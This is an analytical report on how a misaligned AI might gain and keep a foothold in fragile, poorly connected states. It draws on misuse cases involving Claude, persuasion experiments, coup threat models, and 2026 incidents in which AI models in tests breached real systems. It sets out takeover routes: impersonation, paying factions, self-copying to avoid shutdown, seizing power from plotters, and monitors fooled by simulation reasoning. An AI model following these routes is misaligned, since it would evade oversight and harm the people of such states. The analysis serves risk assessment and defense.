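Kempkey and colleagues argue that a long war can lead a fragile state to give an AI power voluntarily. War draws officials, money and political attention away from ordinary administration, which makes AI an attractive substitute for the missing people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. If the AI were misaligned, the military files and internal messages that came with this work would give it a more accurate picture of its situation, and the power to issue orders would let it act on hidden goals. If it could also act without human approval, signs of misalignment might go unnoticed for longer.

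None of this requires the population to be online. An AI that drafts a general's orders needs electricity, a computer at headquarters, and either a connection to the company that runs the model or a downloaded copy. The troops can get their orders by radio or on paper.

Kempkey and colleagues describe no state that has done this. They say researchers still need to test whether conflict makes leaders feel more threatened, and whether threatened leaders give AI more power. War could also make leaders wary of unpredictable systems, because mistakes would do more harm. The argument also depends on fragile states getting access to highly capable AI, which Kempkey and colleagues think could happen through models that anyone can download.

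The nearest real example comes from Mali and is described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and tries to infer who is meeting in secret. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and the consultant removed the warrant requirement for this feature. Anthropic stopped the design work by banning the consultant's account, but it could not stop the platform because that language model is not Claude and runs on local machines.

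Mali fits the argument only in part. The AI took over work from software engineers and analysts, but nothing suggests that the war had driven those people away. Officers still choose which numbers to look up, and the platform would be useless in a country without phones. Even so, one consultant was enough to put a language model inside a security service, where its text can influence whom officers suspect. A misaligned model could add a name to that text or leave one out.

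Kempkey and colleagues offer two counterarguments. Officials might keep the power to check and override what an AI does. AI might also strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and coordination and by reducing corruption. For example, a defense ministry could use it to find soldiers who exist only on the payroll and use the savings to pay actual soldiers. Kempkey and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether AI assists officials or replaces them.

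The first counterargument is least convincing for states that have run out of skilled people, which are the states the original argument fits best. Overriding an AI takes people who have time to read its proposals and know enough to disagree with them. A state that adopted AI because it lacked such people may keep the right to override it but never use that right. AI is therefore more likely to strengthen the administration in a poor country at peace than in one that has been at war for many years.

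A collapsed government also has little authority to hand over. If a ministry controls only the capital and a few roads, an AI that runs the ministry controls no more than that. The government's weakness, rather than its lack of computers, makes a collapsed state harder to take over from the top.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

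The AI shifted opinions more than every group of people it competed with. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 4.6.

In the remaining experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

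Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims in a conversation changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

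Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when users choose the subject. They recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's position on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

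Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

The chatbot covertly brought up a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the message. This happened even though the researchers had picked a topic with many openings and, partway through, added economic news and suggested questions to create more. When the message did appear, it was weak, because a passing mention is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

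### Persuasion where few people are online

Both teams studied people who were already online. In the Central African Republic, about 14% of the population uses the internet. If the American results applied there and every internet user had one openly persuasive conversation with an AI, the 21-point shift among users would amount to about 3 points across the whole population. Covert persuasion would produce a shift of about a seventh of a point. Low digitization therefore offers protection against mass persuasion by chatbot.

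Radio can carry AI-generated material to people who have no internet connection or phone. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the station in 2017.

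But a broadcast loses most of what made AI persuasive in the experiments, because the presenter speaks at human speed and cannot answer a listener's objections. Velez and colleagues compare the small effect of their covert chatbot to that of campaign advertisements, and radio propaganda is probably closer to an advertisement than to a conversation. Anthropic's evidence from Bangui concerns how widely the material spread and does not show whether it changed anyone's mind.

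In a fragile state, an AI may be able to gain power without persuading the public, because power often depends on a few hundred ministers, commanders, elders and traders. Most of them probably have smartphones, and some have satellite terminals, even where few other people are online. An AI could hold a long, separate conversation with each of them. These would be much more like the open conversations that moved opinions by 21 points than like the eight weeks of hints.

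The effect is unlikely to be as large on commanders, though. Participants in the experiments lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while a commander who changes sides risks his life and his followers' pay. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only English speakers in text conversations with strangers. They warn that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, so a commander's brother might be harder to outdo than a champion debater.

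An AI could instead pretend to be someone the target trusts. Anthropic uncovered an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist and copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize an AI was involved. Impersonation would be riskier where people do business face to face, since the target might mention the conversation to the real person.

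An AI can persuade an official more easily once the official consults it every day, because the official then raises political questions unprompted. Velez and colleagues note that people who discuss politics with chatbots tend to hold the views that are hardest to change. But an adviser can influence an official without changing their convictions. It may only need to make one option look practical and another hopeless.

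### AI-enabled coups

An AI could also gain power by helping a faction to seize it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use advanced AI to take over a state, lists three developments that would make coups easier:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers build AI systems with secret loyalties, which institutions then adopt without knowing it.
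- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

Loyal or secretly loyal AI is useful to plotters only if the army or government relies on AI. Exclusive access to AI can help them even where neither does, so it is the greater danger in a country with few computers. The plotters might not need a large force either. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

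Forethought is mainly concerned with company executives, heads of state and military officials who control AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Less capable AI may be enough in a fragile state, where a faction only has to outdo its local rivals. But plotters there have often succeeded without AI, which makes it harder to say how much difference AI would make.

Some historical evidence supports the prediction that AI-enabled coups will start in developing countries, beyond the reach of AI companies' safeguards. In Guatemala, land held by the United Fruit Company, a US business, helped bring about the 1954 coup. An AI company or a foreign government might similarly help a small group take power in return for mining rights.

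But some safeguards do apply abroad. The operator in Bangui asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used accusations from anonymous sources instead. Anthropic later banned the account. Anthropic has no such control over models that people download and run themselves, as Mali's intelligence service does.

### How people have used Claude in African conflicts and politics

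People directed all of the African operations that Anthropic describes. Claude was their tool, and none of these cases involves an AI seeking power for itself. Four were influence operations, which Anthropic rated on a six-point scale of how far the material spread:

| Target | Who ran the operation | What they used Claude for | Reach (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Russian-speaking operator in Bangui | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | 4 |
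| Sudan's war and the Muslim Brotherhood | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for a UN session, reports under a copied identity, files on critics | 3 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, among other countries | French advertising agency | Fake news sites, with 318 articles about the country | 2 |
| Kenya | One unidentified person | Batches of 50 tweets posing as ordinary citizens' opinions | 1 |

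The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) calls influence campaigns arguably the most staggering use of Claude in Africa. That may be true by volume, but most of the material had few readers. Most of the articles from the French agency's sites drew little visible response, and the Kenyan tweets did not reach any real people. AI had made the text easier to produce, but an audience was still hard to get, and the operation with the widest reach had a radio station.

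The operator in Bangui also used Claude to manage people. Claude wrote contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and it drafted the criteria for scoring their articles. After the articles were scored, it recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. The employees could do physical work that software can't, such as speaking on air.

Two of Anthropic's cases from outside Africa are closer to what an AI would need in order to work through a faction. In one, a China-based operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude helped identify people under financial stress or separated from their families, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The operator offered some of the people money for information. Anthropic does not report whether anyone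 accepted.

In northern Yemen, a group developing rockets and missiles used Claude in place of software engineers. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Yemen is one of the least connected countries in the world, but the group only needed its own internet connection.

### Could an AI do this without a human user?

In these cases, people supplied much of what an AI would find hardest to get. Wagner had set up the radio station years before anyone used Claude there. The group in Yemen already had rocket hardware and knew how to work with it. Even in the most automated hacking operations in Anthropic's report, people chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. The cases are therefore good evidence that text, translation and software are useful tools in countries where few people are online, but weak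 evidence that an AI could find the money, staff and equipment by itself. They also do not show whether an AI would try.

An AI acting for itself would have some advantages over these users. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, and Claude declined several from the operator recruiting in Syria. Anthropic banned both when it found them. A misaligned AI running on unmonitored computers would not have its requests refused or its access cut off in this way.

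An AI could offer a faction engineering, planning or money in return for electricity, protection and recruits. The Yemeni group's persistence suggests armed groups want this kind of help. But the AI would have to compete with foreign governments, which can send weapons and soldiers as well as advice. The faction could also take the AI's designs and then switch it off. To prevent this, the AI would need to keep copies of itself elsewhere or provide something the faction needed every week, such as pay for its fighters.

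Forethought raises the possibility that plotters might stage a coup with an AI they wrongly believed to be loyal, and that the AI would later seize power from them. If the army relied on autonomous weapons, the AI could turn those weapons against the new rulers. Where soldiers carry rifles and know their commanders by sight, the AI would have to get the soldiers to obey it. It might manage this for a while by sending orders and pay in a commander's name, until the commander turned up in person and gave different orders. Low digitization would then protect the country even after the AI had gained a foothold, by making it harder for the AI to rule without people's cooperation.

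## Would a fragile state notice an AI foothold, and could it remove one?

An AI that needs people's cooperation can keep it for years if nobody realizes they are cooperating with an AI. Kempkey and colleagues argue that to stop such an AI, people have to observe that something is wrong, attribute it to an AI, and then intervene, and that war can block each step. People in a conflict zone may lack reliable information or the tools to trace a problem to an AI. There may also be nobody with the uncontested jurisdiction, physical access and security needed to inspect a machine and shut it down.

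Kempkey and colleagues give no real example of this. The closest evidence on the first two steps comes from 2026, when AI models entered real organizations' systems during tests. For recovery, the closest case is Costa Rica, where criminals paralyzed much of the government in 2022. Costa Rica is a stable democracy, so recovery would probably be harder for a collapsing state.

### Observing that something is wrong

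To notice an intruder, an organization needs records of what happens on its computers, mostly logs of who signed in, from where, and what they did. It has to store the logs where an intruder can't delete them, and they have to be read by someone who knows what an ordinary week looks like. That person also needs permission to read them. A computer emergency response team that answers to the telecom ministry may have no right to see the logs of the army, the central bank or a foreign phone company.

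Detecting footholds outside computers requires other records, such as a company register. A regulator can spot unexplained payments to a militia only if banks and phone companies report large transfers.

About 140 countries had an active national CERT in 2024, by ITU's count. Sudan, Somalia, Libya and Afghanistan have all founded one. It is much harder to establish whether these teams still work, because such counts reveal little about how many staff a team has or whether anyone would answer a call at night. Sudan's team belongs to the telecom regulator, which had its headquarters in Khartoum when the RSF overran most of the city. Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* that most low-income and lower-middle-income countries rank in the bottom half of ITU's cybersecurity index, which scores governments on their laws, technical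 measures and other commitments.

### Who noticed when AI models entered real systems

AI developers test their models' hacking skills by giving them made-up targets to break into. In 2026 several models went beyond these targets and entered, or tried to enter, real organizations' systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, itself caught an intrusion by models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found three incidents, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed three more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, described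 its own case in *Incident Report*, and Willison (2026) quotes the dates from AISI's technical paper. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a case at Meta.

| Whose test | When it happened | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | Who told the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, the victim; OpenAI's security team also saw unusual activity | A few days at most | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI told it whose models they were |
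| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onward | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic | About seven months | Anthropic |
| Google | May | Apparently Irregular, the company running the tests | About two months | Google |
| AISI | July 25–28 | AISI's security team | Three days | The attempts failed, with no known harm |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed on its own. It employs AI engineers and used a language model to sort its security alerts, so few organizations of its size are better prepared. When Anthropic began contacting its first three victims on July 27, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything. Google's statement did not cover whether its victims had noticed.

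The developers found out because they keep a transcript of what each model does in a test. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, still missed the January incident. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If a misaligned AI ran on computers it had rented for itself, no company would be reading its transcripts. Detection would then depend mainly on the victims, and two of the three victims whose reactions are known had noticed nothing.

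These models were also easier to catch than an AI seeking a lasting foothold would be, because they weren't hiding. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases. But each of its test runs involved only about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A foothold has to last much longer, which gives people more chances to notice it.

Having more time to notice an AI foothold helps a poorly monitored country less than a well-monitored one. In a hypothetical example, one country has a 30% chance of noticing a foothold in any given month and another has a 3% chance. After six months, the first has an 88% chance of having noticed it and the second a 17% chance. If the foothold becomes impossible to remove after a year, the second country has about a 69% chance of not noticing it in time.

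AI could do some of the monitoring that a fragile state has no staff for. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, and those that block a model's actions as it works reliably caught them. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the most worrying case, in which the model had reasoned that its surroundings were a simulation and the monitor accepted that conclusion. A ministry that relied on one automated monitor, with nobody checking its output, could miss a similar case.

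*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that hacking by AI tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This offers some reassurance to a country that monitors its networks, but much less to one where nobody keeps logs. Newer models may also be harder to detect.

### Attributing it to an AI

Hugging Face, one of the world's best-known AI companies, could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion into its systems, taking many thousands of actions over a weekend. It could not tell whether the system was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. It needed OpenAI to identify the models. Five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.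 Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the same sequence.

Investigators often identify human hackers by their habits. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) lists reused malware, recognizable attack designs, and where attacks come from. An AI that wrote new tools each time and rented computers in several countries would leave fewer such clues.

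If army orders went astray or money disappeared during a civil war, officials would probably blame the enemy or a corrupt colleague. They might arrest or attack the wrong people while the AI carried on. Governments could also blame a rogue AI for their own actions, such as cutting off a rebellious province, and few outsiders could check.

Kempkey and colleagues also warn that when several armies, militias and foreign backers use AI in the same war, the interaction between two systems can cause a failure even if neither is misaligned. One side's system might escalate the fighting in response to the other's, and an operator who sees only one of them may not understand why. The researchers think this is most likely in proxy wars and regional wars with many parties, and less likely where each system works in isolation.

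Identifying the attacker matters more when the foothold consists of people and money than when it is an intruder on a server. Hugging Face removed such an intruder without knowing which model it was fighting. But police who think they have found an ordinary front company will arrest its director and close the case, and the AI can hire another director.

### Intervening where nobody is in charge

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords and access keys the intruder might have stolen. This takes spare machines, clean copies of software and staff who can work around the clock. It also takes undisputed authority over the computers, which a government in a civil war may lack.

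Suppose an AI runs on servers in a building that a militia guards. The government would have to win a battle or strike a deal to get in, and the militia may be earning money from the arrangement. If the building is in territory run by an authority that other countries don't recognize, as in parts of Yemen and Libya, foreign governments may not know whom to ask for help, or may not want to ask. A foreign army could destroy the building, but it would first need convincing evidence of what was inside, and the war has made it difficult to observe activity there and trace it to an AI.

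Where an army uses the AI, switching it off can be dangerous for the people who do it. Kempkey and colleagues expect leaders at war to adopt AI early if they believe that the first side to use it will gain a decisive advantage. Adoption is hard to reverse once an army has built its equipment and routines around the system. A general who distrusted the AI would have to disable part of the army's command during a war, based only on suspicion. This argument depends on leaders believing in the advantage, and some armies adopt new technology slowly.

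If the AI runs abroad, the government needs help from the company that hosts it, or from the country where the servers are, to remove it. A contact at the company would help, but a government that cannot staff its embassies probably doesn't have one.

### Costa Rica's two-month emergency

In 2022, criminals attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware, malware that locks files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. Vergara Cobos and colleagues, writing for the World Bank, count almost 30 affected agencies, including the finance ministry, the social security fund and the online tax system. The attack lasted 56 days. The government declared a state of national emergency, the first any country had declared over a cyberattack, and shut down computers it used to collect taxes, control customs and serve benefit recipients.

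Vergara Cobos and colleagues put the loss at about $30 million a day, or $1.6 billion in total, equal to 2.3% of the country's GDP. Other World Bank texts differ slightly. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* puts the loss at 2.4% of annual GDP, across more than 20 agencies and nearly two months, while *Building cyber resilience at national scale* gives losses of "up to" 2.4%. These differences matter less than the method, which seems to have been to multiply the daily loss by about 56. That would treat the last day as just as costly as the first, although governments usually restore some services or find workarounds over time.

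When criminals attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware in 2022, it had several advantages over a collapsing state. The criminals demanded money, so officials knew there was an intruder and what it wanted. No armed group disputed the government's control of its ministries. The country had founded a national computer emergency response team ten years earlier, and foreign governments and technology companies sent help. The emergency still lasted about two months. A government without these advantages would probably take longer to recover, and it might not start responding at all if the intruder stayed hidden.

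The case also gives some support to the claim that low digitization protects a state. The attack was so expensive because Costa Rica collected taxes and controlled imports by computer rather than on paper. The government stayed in power throughout, so the loss of 2.3% of GDP shows how much an attack can disrupt a country, not how close it brings the country to a takeover.

Whether outsiders help depends partly on how serious they think an event is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and does the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

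The line between the first two categories is an economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance. A small, poor country could be in ruins before its losses reached that threshold. A permanent takeover of one such country also fits neither "bounded" nor "strict" well, because the people there could not undo it but the rest of humanity would survive. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing emergency response plans that are broad and easy to carry out. If rich countries write those plans around their own losses, an AI takeover of a fragile state might not trigger them.

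### Why weak defenses may no longer be safe

Many badly defended organizations have escaped serious attack so far. Murphy and Stone argue that this is because vulnerable organizations far outnumber the people skilled enough to break into them, so attackers choose the targets that pay best and leave the rest alone. Murphy and Stone call the neglected ones "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes, often because their managers assume nobody will bother to attack them.

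Such organizations are common in rich countries too. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

AI makes more targets worth attacking because it lowers the cost of each attack. Suppose that breaking into a provincial land office would bring in $500 on average but take $3,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. A rational criminal wouldn't try it. In the tests that Britain's cybersecurity agency reported in March 2026, one full attempt by an AI against a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, the land office would be worth attacking.

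No public model could complete that simulated attack in March. By July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest closed models could complete a different one in six or seven out of ten attempts. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it, completed it in one out of ten. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards. The simulated network was also weakly defended, which makes the result more relevant to a poor ministry than to a bank.

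Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers find flaws and exploit them sooner, so a neglected organization that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. They cite Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra spending by both attackers and defenders tends to favor the attacker when both spend little, and the defender when both spend a lot, because the defender can eventually find and fix nearly every flaw. Most fragile states spend little, and they can't afford to spend a lot while soldiers and teachers go unpaid.

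All of this concerns companies and criminals who want money. It applies fairly well to governments, since a ministry can run old software for the same reasons as a company. It applies less well to a misaligned AI, which might want a foothold in a land office for the land records, even if the break-in made no money. The threat of prison, which deters some human hackers, would not deter it. But an AI would still need some reason to choose that country, and the country's poverty and poor connectivity may still lead it to choose another.

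### Countries without access to the best defensive AI

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face's AI tools completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. A country can defend itself this way only if it can get a capable model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the most advanced models is becoming part of national defense, and that the US and China can take that access away.

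In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A country with no alliance, no contract and an unrecognized government would have even less to bargain with. It also could not build a replacement, since the US and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use to create and run such models.

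Access to a commercial model may not be enough. When Hugging Face tried to analyze an intrusion into its systems with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could download and run on its own computers.

That workaround is the best reply to the argument about access. A foreign government cannot easily recall a model that a defender has already downloaded, and running it locally keeps sensitive data inside the country. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such models alongside guarantees of access, shared regional facilities and training for local experts. But Hugging Face had powerful computers and engineers who knew how to run the model. A CERT with four staff and unreliable electricity may be able to download the model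 but not run it.

Woodward and Rogoyski also stress that the danger from losing access lies mostly in the future. Intruders still get in mainly through unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet, all of which an organization can fix without advanced AI. This argument has weakened over the past year. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet before they entered Hugging Face, and good passwords alone would not have stopped them. But these basic fixes still come first for a ministry that has never changed its default passwords.

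### Help from outside

Foreigners may notice a foothold that the country itself misses, an objection Kempkey and colleagues raise to their own argument. Satellite images and open-source investigators, who piece together public evidence, can make events in a war zone increasingly visible, and AI helps with this. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that getting anyone to intervene may be the bigger obstacle.

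Low digitization could even help these observers. A building full of AI computers uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. It would be one of many in a rich country, but a satellite might easily pick it out at night in South Sudan, where most people have no electricity. Someone would still have to look, and a hospital or mine with its own generators could appear similar.

Satellites can't detect an AI adviser on a general's phone or a monthly payment to a militia. Foreign companies are better placed to do so. Anthropic, working from the US, discovered the surveillance platform in Mali and the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In an incident during one of Anthropic's own tests, automatic security systems at PyPI, a public software registry, removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude posted it. But each company mostly monitors its own service, and Anthropic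 could not monitor the local model that the platform in Mali uses.

Outside help does most to weaken the claim that fragile states are defenseless when a foothold involves a large foreign service, and least when the foothold stays on local machines or works through local people. It also depends on foreigners wanting to help. Ukraine received a great deal of such help during its war, but not every fragile state has foreign supporters who would do the same.

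Neighbors and colleagues may also notice signs of a foothold. An AI that works through people will give many of them reason to wonder who is paying. In a town where everyone knows the traders, people will talk about a new company with plenty of cash and no visible owner. That talk can reveal a foothold without any computer logs, although people who profit from the company or fear its guards may keep quiet.

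### Cutting the network, as Afghanistan did

A poorly connected government can defend itself by disconnecting the whole country, a step that a rich state could hardly tolerate. In September 2025, the Taliban government cut fiber-optic internet in several Afghan provinces, where local officials said the aim was to prevent immorality. On September 29, it cut nearly all internet and phone service nationwide. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured traffic at about 1% of its usual level, and service returned after roughly 48 hours.

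The effects reached far beyond the minority of Afghans who use the internet. Mobile phones stopped working because they depended on the same fiber lines. Airlines canceled flights at Kabul's airport. Banks could not process payments, and families could not receive money from relatives abroad. Aid agencies still helping survivors of an earthquake that had struck the east a month earlier had to fall back on radio and a few satellite links. Women and girls whom the Taliban had barred from schools lost their online classes.

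The Taliban's shutdown suggests what the same defense would achieve against an AI. An AI hosted abroad would lose contact with most people and machines in the country, so it could not send orders, move money on local networks or impersonate officials by phone. Technicians could use the pause to clean infected computers. But the AI would keep running and would keep any foreign bank accounts and helpers it had. It could wait out a two-day shutdown with little loss and try again when service returned. Starlink's spread in Sudan despite a government ban suggests that helpers with satellite terminals might not lose contact at all.

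If the AI were running on computers inside the country, disconnecting from the internet could make things worse. The AI would keep running wherever it had electricity, while the CERT could no longer download fixes and foreign companies could no longer see what was happening. A long shutdown would also weaken the government sooner than the AI, because soldiers and traders need to be paid.

The government must also control the equipment it wants to switch off. The Taliban held all of Afghanistan's major cities and could order the phone companies to switch it off. Sudan's government could not have done this in February 2024, because the RSF held the central equipment.

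## What do cross-country records of cyber incidents show?

Sudan's blackout and Costa Rica's emergency are single cases. Records covering most of the world can help show whether less digitized states generally suffer fewer attacks, and whether weaker defenses cancel out that advantage. The World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, by Estefania Vergara Cobos, draws on one of the broadest collections of incident records. In its data, low-income countries have little to attack and weak defenses, but some middle-income countries look worse off.

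### How the World Bank counted incidents

Reliable official data on cyberattacks is scarce, so the World Bank's researchers counted attacks reported in the news. They started with about 5 million articles in 98 languages, covering 2017 to 2022. Removing duplicate headlines left 2.9 million. The researchers translated these into English, kept the 387,000 that contained words related to cybersecurity, and removed repeated reports of the same incident, which left 80,000. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to pick out reports of actual hacking, and a manual check reduced these to about 30,000 incidents in 179 countries.

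They combined this list with a University of Maryland database of more than 14,000 incidents from 2014 to early 2024. The university's researchers checked each incident by hand and recorded its motive and the industry it hit. But they relied on English-language websites, and their database covers only a third of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's figures on motives and industries come from this database, so they are least reliable for many of the most fragile states.

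High-income countries account for about 70% of recorded cyber incidents but only about a fifth of the world's internet users. Per user, they have roughly eight times as many recorded incidents as all other countries. Attackers may target countries with more computers and money, but attacks in rich countries may also be more likely to make the news.

### Exposure and protection

The World Bank also plots countries by exposure and protection, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The exposure index combines 23 variables on technology, the economy, politics and past cyber incidents. The protection scale is ITU's index of governments' cybersecurity commitments. The median country scores about 22 for exposure and 81 for protection.

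Most high-income countries, along with Brazil and Mexico, are above the median on both exposure and protection, while most low-income countries are below it on both. The World Bank thinks relative risk may be highest in a group of middle-income countries with above-median exposure and below-median protection. Its report *From Fiction to Reality* names Venezuela and Argentina as examples. Low-income countries have the second-highest relative risk, and the World Bank warns that rapid digitization could push them into the riskiest group unless their defenses keep improving.

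The plot partly supports both sides of the debate. Low-income countries avoid the riskiest group only because their exposure is low, which fits the claim that low digitization protects fragile states. Their protection scores are also low, which fits the claim that they are defenseless. But income is a rough guide to fragility. Fragile states are more often middle-income than low-income, and some of the middle-income ones may belong in the riskiest group.

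The exposure index also measures more than the systems an attacker can reach. It includes political stability, so unrest raises a country's score even if no more computers are connected. It also includes the number of disclosed incidents, so a country that hides its attacks gets a lower score. Because past attacks are already part of the score, the plot cannot show whether exposure leads to more attacks.

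### Growth by income group

Worldwide, disclosed cyber incidents grew by an average of 21% a year from 2014 to 2023. The World Bank's headline growth rates leave out low-income countries, the group most relevant to this question.

| Income group | Average yearly growth in disclosed incidents, 2014–2023 | Median protection score, 2024 | Average gain in protection score, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
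| Low | No headline figure | 45 | 24 points |
| Lower-middle | 17% | 63 | 17 points |
| Upper-middle | 37% | 66 | 13 points |
| High | 22% | 94 | 4 points |

Cyber incidents grew fastest in upper-middle-income countries, whose protection scores are barely higher than those of lower-middle-income countries. This fits the idea that the danger peaks partway through digitization, when a country has many systems that can be attacked but has not yet learned to defend them.

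The growth rates depend heavily on the database, though. Vergara Cobos and colleagues found that since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, incidents had increased by 24% a year in the Maryland database but by only 4% a year in the multilingual one.

Protection seems to slow the growth in incidents somewhat. Between 2014 and 2023, the yearly number of disclosed incidents roughly tripled in countries that started with low protection scores and doubled in those that started with high ones. Part of this gap may be because countries with low scores also started with fewer recorded incidents, so a smaller increase was enough to triple their number.

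The World Bank also compared 85 countries using 2022 data. Politically stable countries had about 81% fewer disclosed incidents than unstable ones, after allowing for differences such as internet use and income. This supports part of the weak-target assumption, the belief that war and institutional damage make a country an easier target. It suggests unstable countries are attacked more, but it doesn't show that attacks on them are more likely to succeed. 2022 was also unusual because Russia's invasion of Ukraine coincided with a surge of attacks across Europe.

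### Does the average attack do more damage in poorer countries?

According to *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, estimates suggest that the average disclosed incident has a larger impact in developing countries than in rich ones. This is plausible because governments there have less money and fewer specialists for repairs, but the statistical evidence is limited.

Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared changes in the number of incidents with changes in GDP per person. In the Maryland data, a doubling of incidents is associated with about 1% lower GDP per person in developing countries and 0.6% lower in rich ones. The estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. In the multilingual data, neither association is statistically significant.

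These results are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Unemployment pushes some people with computer skills into crime, so a recession could lead to more attacks.

Selective reporting could also exaggerate the damage attacks do in poor countries. If only the worst attacks there reach the news, while minor ones also get coverage in rich countries, the average recorded attack will look more harmful in poor countries even if the typical attack is equally harmful in both.

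### Are stronger states better protected?

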